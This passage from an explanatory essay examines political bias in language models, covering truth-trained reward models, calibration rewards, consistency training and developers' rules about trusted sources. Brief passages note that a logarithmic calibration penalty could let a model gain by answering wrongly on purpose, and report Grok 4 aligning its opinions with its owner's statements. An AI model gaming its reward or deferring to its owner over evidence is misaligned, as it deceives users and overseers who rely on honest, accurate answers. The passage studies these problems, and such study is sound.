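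The researchers then applied these probes to 360 statements on 12 controversial topics, including climate change, the COVID-19 pandemic and election integrity. When the model had no instructions about political identity, the probes rated as true most statements that liberals would typically endorse. The standard probe gave these statements a median probability of 86% of being true. When the researchers told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, the median rose to 98%. When they told it to respond as a conservative Republican, the median fell well below 50% for all three kinds of probe. The probabilities for statements that conservatives would typically endorse shifted the other way.

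The first result resembles the MIT finding in that a truth detector trained on neutral facts favoured liberal statements. But the detector rated the same sentence differently when the model was instructed to take on a different political role, so it seems to have picked up what counts as true from the perspective the model was adopting, rather than simply how left-leaning a statement was. If that is right, a truth-trained reward model could have a political lean because its base model adopts a left-leaning perspective by default, even if every truth label is neutral.

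Kozlowski and colleagues' results call for caution for two reasons. They used a chat model that had already had alignment training, so its default perspective may not come from pretraining. Some of their controversial statements also have well-established answers. For example, a probe that classifies the claim that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election as false is correct, whatever the politics of the people who believe the claim.

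### Whether style explains it

Reward models often respond to features unrelated to quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five good reward models, including the best available, and found that they still had biases related to length, overconfidence and the styles of particular language models. A reward model trained on truth labels could similarly learn to associate truth with a certain style, then favour the political side whose statements are closer to that style.

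Fulay and colleagues checked for this with a much simpler program that uses only sequences of one to three words. They trained it on the same datasets and had it score the same political statements. When trained on the facts written by chatbots, it leaned the same way as the reward models, so style is the most likely explanation for the reward models' lean in those three of the 12 combinations. With the other datasets, its lean had no clear relationship to that of the reward models.

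This rules out only the simplest kinds of stylistic bias. The paper's nine sample pairs of political statements suggest a subtler one. The left-leaning statement usually supports something, such as clean energy, public transport or a basic income, while the right-leaning one often opposes it, using words like "distort", "waste" and "discourages". False statements in FEVER are often negative too, like the one about Bolt, so a reward model might have learned to give lower scores to statements that deny or oppose things.

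Such a model would lean left on many topics but right on the death penalty, which conservatives usually support and liberals usually oppose. The truth-trained models leaned furthest right on the death penalty. They also leaned very slightly right on healthcare, which the idea doesn't explain, since the left usually wants to expand a programme there. But the word-counting program couldn't have ruled the idea out, because it can't connect phrases that share no words, such as "distort the market" and "incapable of competing". A language model can detect that both are negative.

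Using GPT-3.5 to write the statements adds to the uncertainty. Fulay and colleagues say they told it to make each pair similar in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix contains no such instruction. When they had a small Google model check the statements, it rated the left-leaning ones 81% likely to be liberal on average, but the right-leaning ones only 65% likely to be conservative. Some of the right-leaning statements apparently sounded liberal, such as one about parents' freedom to choose early childhood education. Statements by real politicians or voters from both parties would be a better test.

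### Facts inside the political statements

A reward model can score a political statement higher because it contains a true claim. "Investing in clean energy technologies will create jobs" is partly a prediction, and so is the claim that a universal basic income discourages work. If the left-leaning statements contain more true claims, an accurate reward model should score them higher, and its apparent political lean would be due only to accuracy.

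In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left, partly because the far right more often rejects expert conclusions on climate change and vaccines. He cites the MIT study as evidence, suggesting that its models leaned left because accepting the scientific consensus is also the liberal position.

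The study is weak evidence for this claim. If scientific consensus were the cause, the lean should have been strongest on topics such as climate change. But it was more than three times as strong on labour unions, where people disagree largely about whose interests should come first. A model with 160 million parameters also probably encodes too little economics to predict whether a basic income discourages work.

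Hagendorff is right that a truthful model will contradict one party more often if that party's supporters believe more falsehoods. But this argument applies to factual claims and doesn't explain why a model would prefer the left-leaning side of a value dispute. Many of the MIT pairs are close to pure value disputes, such as whether a woman should have the right to choose an abortion. Fulay and colleagues didn't separate these from pairs containing factual claims. If the lean were equally strong on the value disputes, accuracy couldn't explain it.

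Some evidence from another model suggests that a lean can appear on questions that don't depend on facts. Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes to recognise immoral acts, using uncontroversial examples such as lying to a supervisor about being sick. When the model was given no special instructions, these probes classified nearly all liberal positions on moral controversies as acceptable. However, these probes were trained to judge morality, and nobody has shown that truth probes behave the same way on pure value disputes.

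### The experiment that would decide

A better experiment would keep the MIT design but change one part at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the original lean is real and that explanation alone accounts for it.

| Change to the experiment | If the labels leaned | If pretraining linked truth with the left | If style was the cause | If facts were the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
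| Use only labels that anyone can check, such as distances and sports results, worded like the originals | Lean disappears | Lean stays | Lean stays | Lean stays |
| Start from a base model that read more accurate right-leaning text | Lean stays | Lean shrinks or reverses | Lean stays | Lean stays |
| Rewrite the political statements so that each side supports and opposes things equally often, in the same tone | Lean stays | Lean stays | Lean disappears | Lean stays |
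| Use only political statements with no checkable claims | Lean stays | Lean stays | Lean stays | Lean disappears |

If the lean has several causes, some of the changes would reduce it without removing it. Testing every combination of changes would show how much each contributes.

The researchers should first train models on correct, shuffled and reversed labels, using many random starting points. If the lean doesn't depend on the labels, there is no effect of truthfulness training to explain. If the lean reverses when the labels do, the models are using some difference between the true and false statements, which could be their truth or only their style.

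The researchers would also need to know how much training changes a model's preferences for no meaningful reason. In their study of social media posters' jobs, AlDahoul and Zaki measured how much training changed the models' reactions to irrelevant details, such as a poster's star sign, favourite colour or pet. They counted an effect of the poster's job only if it was clearly larger than these changes, and they fixed their decision rules before collecting any data. A study of political lean could measure such irrelevant changes with pairs of statements about cats and dogs, or summer and winter.

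Most of this would take little computing power. Fulay and colleagues estimate that all 60 of their training runs took about 20 hours on a single graphics processor, so repeating them with shuffled and reversed labels would take about another 40 hours. Pretraining even a fairly small base model from scratch would take far more computing power. A less demanding substitute would be to continue pretraining copies of an existing model, one on accurate left-leaning text and another on equally accurate right-leaning text.

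The last step would be to train assistants with the reward models, since the MIT team studied only the models' scores. Reinforcement learning might amplify a gap of 0.05, or the gap might make no noticeable difference to what the assistant writes. The researchers should let the assistants answer in their own words as well as asking them to agree or disagree. Tam argues that forced-choice questionnaires can make a model look partisan when it would otherwise have given a balanced answer.

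## Methods for separating facts from the values that come with them

Developers can try to reduce a model's lean without knowing which stage of training caused it. They can replace the verdicts they use as truth labels, have the model word its answers differently, or reward it for treating both sides alike. No single method deals with all of wording, selection, standards of proof and recommendations, and some can make a model less accurate.

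### Labels from outcomes

If a developer trains a model on what happened instead of on what an institution concluded, the institution's standard of proof doesn't affect the training. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes such an experiment with more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. For each question, a small open model searched the web, using only information from before a cutoff date, then gave a probability. Its reward depended on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). An 80% forecast gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

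Training improved the model's calibration by 30–40%. On 265 questions, its average penalty on a variant of the Brier score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025. The difference is too small to mean much, but the result is impressive because Opus 4.5 cost about 20 times as much to run.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) used a logarithmic score instead. A model made four forecasts of each event. Once the outcome was known, training made the model more likely to produce forecasts like those that had scored better than the average of the four.

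Both scores, like log loss, reward a model for matching the frequencies in its labels. When the labels are outcomes, those frequencies are the rates at which events happen, so the ten-point gap caused by an institution's double standard would disappear.

Checking forecasts against outcomes doesn't remove the values involved in choosing questions or defining terms. Somebody has to decide which events are worth forecasting, and bettors may care more about elections than about care homes. An official count can settle whether unemployment rose above 5%, but only after a statistics office has decided whether people who have given up looking for work count as unemployed.

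*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, lists more practical problems. Outcomes arrive late, and one outcome gives little information about which of a model's many searches helped. Some training set-ups may teach a model only to state how often such events usually happen. The answers to old questions may also be in the pretraining text, so the model can remember them instead of forecasting. The survey recommends testing models on questions that were still open during training.

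Good calibration on elections and prices may not carry over to claims that no outcome will ever settle, such as whether a past minimum-wage rise reduced youth employment. A researcher could test this by training one model on outcomes and another on fact-checkers' verdicts, then comparing their probabilities for disputed causal claims. If the differences consistently favoured one side, at least one model would have a slant.

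### Labels that show their source and standard

Developers will still need verdicts for many claims, but they can record who gave each verdict, when, on what evidence and by what standard. For example, a food regulator might accept the claim "this additive is safe" only when it puts the probability above 90%. If the regulator rejects the claim, the developer can record "the regulator put this below 90%" instead of "false", and then penalise the model only for stating a probability above 90%. The label then keeps what the regulator learned about the additive but leaves out its caution about dangerous additives.

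Such a record would also help when a source reverses its position. A developer could find every label that relied on the CDC's old vaccine page and check whether new evidence prompted the change. But few institutions state a numerical standard, and one that does may not apply it consistently. The developer also couldn't use the record to determine which of two disagreeing sources is right.

Politically mixed panels can catch loaded wording, because a word that sounds neutral to one member may annoy another. They work best if the developer asks members separately whether the claim is true and whether the sentence also passes judgement. Otherwise, a member who dislikes the word "lifted" in "lifted out of low pay" may reject an accurate statistic.

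There is some evidence that ordinary readers can judge whether an answer is neutral. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that after a small change to the instructions, users saw many models' answers as more neutral, and more users trusted them. But users may trust an answer that is inaccurate. Panels whose members must agree on a label will also leave many of the most divisive claims unlabeled, as Community Notes does, and they can't detect a value that all their members share.

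### Changing how the model answers

Splitting an answer into atomic claims exposes value judgements that a single verdict on the whole answer would hide, but it doesn't address missing facts. The developer then has to decide what the model should do with each contested claim.

One option is to attribute value judgments to the people who make them. "The policy is cruel" becomes "Refugee charities call the policy cruel", which is a factual claim that anyone can check. OpenAI (2025) includes a version of this in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. On sensitive topics, the models should avoid subjective terms unless they quote somebody or cite a specific source.

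A model can attribute a claim to its source without endorsing it, but the wording can still add a slant, for example through a loaded verb such as "claimed" or by introducing one person as a respected analyst and another as a partisan blogger. Attribution can also create unwarranted doubt. "Doctors say that vaccines don't cause autism" is true, but it makes a settled fact sound like one group's opinion. A sensible rule is to attribute value judgements and disputed findings, and to state well-established facts directly.

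Attribution doesn't reveal the goal behind a recommendation, so the model should state that goal in a conditional, such as "if you give priority to X, then Y". For example, the Model Spec has a sample answer about whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. It says that the money could improve public services, that higher taxes could discourage investment, and that the decision depends partly on values. A conditional answer would go further: "If you care most about funding public services, and the tax would raise more than it loses through avoidance, that is a reason to support it. If you care most about investment, the decision depends on how much investment the tax would prevent."

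An answer written as conditionals tells readers which facts would matter to them, and people who disagree about taxes could accept every sentence. It can still be slanted, because the writer chooses which priorities to list. Including three conditionals that lead to higher taxes and only one that leads to lower taxes has the same problem as selecting facts that favor one side. The conditionals also have to be true. For example, "if you care about the poor, you should support this tax" assumes that the tax would help them.

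For disputed facts, the model can state a probability instead of a verdict. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't encourage this. If it gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, whatever confidence the model states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) added a reward for accurate confidence. If training subtracts the Brier score, the model loses 0.24 points on average for stating 60% confidence and 0.40 for stating 100%. This method substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high, whereas ordinary training made calibration worse.

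Damani and colleagues proved that the method works with penalties that have an upper limit, such as the Brier score. A logarithmic penalty has no limit, and a model trained with it could score higher by giving wrong answers on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 points on average but lose about 0.69, for a total of −0.19. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score zero.

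Rewarding a model for calibration removes bluffing, but the developer still needs an answer key to score it. If the key consists of an institution's verdicts, the model also learns that institution's standard of proof. Probabilities can also be too vague to use. Betz's proposal that scientists keep hedging a statement until it is secure had this problem.

### The ideological Turing test

Attributing a view to its supporters is fair only if the description is accurate. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of this called the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Someone passes by describing an opposing view so well that its supporters can't tell the description from one of their own.

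To run the test on a model, a researcher could show 100 opponents of abortion two accounts of their position, one by the model and one by a fellow opponent, and ask which one the model wrote. If about 50 are right, they are only guessing and the model passes. If 80 are right, the model has probably left out an argument they consider important or used words they wouldn't use. The researcher would repeat the test with supporters of abortion rights. The accounts would have to match in length and style so that readers couldn't just recognise a chatbot's prose.

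Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists passing the ideological Turing test among the company's goals for its models, but the evaluation it reports is the company's paired-request test, which measures whether a model treats mirrored requests alike. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six models on 1,350 pairs of requests, checking whether the two answers in each pair were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

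Two AI graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, agreed on 92% of a sample of pairs of answers, while human graders in a similar test agreed on only 85%. Graders that agree can still miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. People who hold a view would probably notice if an essay meant to defend it never made the case.

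The ideological Turing test removes slanted wording and weak versions of arguments from a model's account of a view, but it doesn't test whether the view is true. A parent who thinks vaccines cause autism might approve an accurate description of that belief, even though the belief is false. The model should therefore use the test to check its description of what supporters believe, and still state in its own voice that vaccines don't cause autism.

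### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Some patterns are visible only across answers, so rewording individual answers won't reveal them. When researchers asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long critique of the religion's institutions and history. Asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered narrower criticisms of particular laws and movements. Either answer might look reasonable alone. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls such differences covert political bias.

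They test for it with 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They ask a model to describe, argue for or give evidence that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, which produces 1,000 pairs of answers. A language model then scores the answers on two measures:

- Sentiment Consistency is higher when the two answers use similar rhetoric and framing. The judge looks for 38 techniques, including loaded words, selective examples and stricter demands for proof from one side.
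- Helpfulness Consistency is higher when answers are direct and substantial instead of evasive.

Using the measures together can reveal failures that one alone would miss. A model that hedges everything can score well on sentiment but poorly on helpfulness, while one that writes propaganda for whichever side the user names will score well on helpfulness but poorly on sentiment. However, Helpfulness Consistency is an average over individual answers, so it doesn't directly measure consistency. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score about the same as one that half-helped both.

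Political Consistency Training uses about 500 prompts for each measure, based on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. The helpfulness prompts ask how good or bad a left- or right-wing position is, and more helpful answers earn a higher reward. The sentiment prompts ask the model to "tell me about" a topic. For each sentiment prompt, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes two reference answers, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. A judge, also Gemini, places the trained model's answer on a five-point scale between them.

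The reward for these prompts is the product of a balance score and a helpfulness score. An answer in the middle of the scale gets 4 for balance, one slightly to either side gets 2, and one at either end gets 1. A substantial answer gets 3 for helpfulness, a fence-sitting answer gets 1, and a broken answer gets 0. A balanced, substantial answer therefore scores 12, a balanced but fence-sitting answer scores 4, and a substantial but heavily slanted answer scores 3.

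Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and had GPT-5.5 judge the results.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's even-handedness instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% |

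The trained model beat every commercial model tested, and its average score was also the highest under three other judges. It had somewhat of an advantage, since it was the only model trained on these criteria. But its score on Anthropic's paired requests, which use different prompts, also rose, from 82% to 98%. Anthropic's instructions made Claude's answers more balanced but less helpful, so they mostly replaced one problem with the other.

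The reported results are good evidence that developers can greatly reduce differences in tone and effort, but none of them measures whether the answers were true.

Treating both sides the same can make a model less accurate when one side has much more evidence. One of the 50 pairs is veganism and the carnivore diet, which consists only of animal products. Researchers have run many controlled trials of vegan diets but very few of all-meat ones. If a user asks for evidence that each diet is good, an accurate model should give more evidence for the first and more warnings about the second. A judge could penalise this difference as a double standard. It might also excuse the difference, because the list of 38 techniques includes false balance, but then the outcome depends on the judge's knowledge of diet research.

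The sentiment reward has a similar weakness. Suppose the left-slanted reference answer is accurate apart from its tone, while the right-slanted one also understates a well-established risk. An answer halfway between them will still understate the risk, though by less. Phan and colleagues write that their method does not change consensus positions, but the reward has no separate term for accuracy to ensure this.

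They recognise that the reference answers matter. If Gemini's two versions are lopsided, the trained model will learn a lopsided idea of balance. When they checked four models as possible writers of these answers, 97.6% of Gemini's pairs differed enough to be usable, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. This shows that Gemini can write two distinct slants, but not that the midpoint between them is fair, so the method in effect makes Gemini the trusted source on what counts as neutral.

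The training also changed values that it didn't target. On a scale where simulated versions of Kamala Harris and Mitt Romney score −9.6 and +9.5, the model's policy preferences moved from −8.1 to −5.0. Some developers would welcome this shift towards the centre, but the model still has policy preferences.

A developer who wants a model to treat political sides evenly, without false balance, could train it to give equal evidence equal weight. The model would judge pairs of invented studies with identical methods and opposite political conclusions, and be penalised for trusting one more than the other. The developer should also measure the model's accuracy before and after training, using a test in which the evidence favours each side on the same number of questions.

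### Whom developers tell their models to trust

Developers also write general rules about sources. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's models should answer factual questions from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When there are several perspectives, the models should give each one attention according to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company has since updated the document, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

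Acceptance usually matches the evidence, but many people may accept a claim with little evidence, and a government body may stop accepting one with plenty. The Model Spec also has deliberate exceptions to neutrality. Models should usually take no position on moral questions such as euthanasia, but should plainly call slavery and genocide wrong.

Anthropic asks its models to be factually accurate on every topic, to prefer neutral terms, and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It has also trained models to answer so that nobody could identify them as liberal or conservative. This training suits disputes about values, but it could discourage accurate answers that happen to sound partisan, such as a plain "no" to the question of whether vaccines cause autism.

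xAI has asked for less deference. The July 2025 instruction about media bias told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Two months earlier, according to Fortune, xAI had warned it not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media. PolitiFact reports that xAI also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

According to The Decoder, Grok said on 8 July that there are "potentially infinite" genders. On 11 July, after xAI told it not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, Grok called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that science recognises only two. xAI changed several instructions at about the same time, so the wording about the media may not have been the main cause. Still, the episode shows how easily a developer can change a model's answers to a question that mixes facts with definitions and values.

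Telling a model to distrust one authority doesn't make it independent, because it may still defer to its owner. xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model searched for what xAI or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the company then added an instruction requiring answers to come from Grok's own independent analysis.

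A developer should overrule an institution only where there is separate evidence that the developer's own method is more accurate, such as a record of predicting outcomes. Suppose the institution answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, the developer's method answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 26% of the questions, and the institution will be right in 18 of every 26 disagreements. A developer who always overrules the institution will therefore be wrong in about 69% of those disagreements.

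A developer that defers too much to trusted sources repeats their mistakes, such as the CDC's reversal on autism, which ample evidence from outside the CDC contradicts. If it defers too little, it replaces a whole profession's judgement with its own or its owner's. The second risk seems worse for most questions, because outsiders can criticise a published verdict more easily than a private decision about training. A good compromise would be to defer by default and publish each exception with the evidence for it.

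### A drinking guideline, taken apart

Public-health advice is a hard test for these methods because it combines evidence with a view about which risks are worth taking. In 2016, the UK's chief medical officers advised that, to keep health risks from alcohol low, "it is safest not to drink more than 14 units a week" (about six pints of ordinary beer) on a regular basis. Modelling for the guideline put the lifetime risk of dying from an alcohol-related cause at about 1% for people who drink that much.

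| Part of the guideline | What it is | Separated version |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking carries health risks. | Well-established fact | "Regular drinking raises the risk of several cancers." |
| The risk at 14 units is about 1%. | Estimate | "Modelling for the UK guideline put the lifetime risk of death at about 1%." |
| That risk is low. | Value judgement | "Whether 1% is low depends on what drinking is worth to you and which other risks you accept." |
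| People shouldn't drink more than this. | Recommendation | "If you want to keep the risk to about 1%, drink no more than 14 units a week." |

A chatbot could give the four separated sentences as its answer and add that people who want the lowest cancer risk should not drink at all. Both wine lovers and people who never drink could accept this answer. The original guideline includes the limit but leaves out that it depends on treating a 1% risk as acceptable.

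Some values remain. The answer measures harm in deaths, so it leaves out the pleasure of drinking with friends and injuries to other people from drunk driving. A writer could add these, but would then have to decide how much space each deserves. Some studies have also found less heart disease among light drinkers than among non-drinkers, and researchers disagree about whether alcohol is the reason. Whatever the wording, a writer must either leave this out and risk frightening people unnecessarily, or include it and risk encouraging them to drink for a benefit that doesn't exist.

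Separating facts from values also makes advice longer and slower to use, which matters more in an emergency. If sewage has leaked into a town's water supply, a chatbot should tell people to boil the water before drinking it. Adding "if you give priority to avoiding illness" would make the advice more logically complete, but almost everyone already has that priority.
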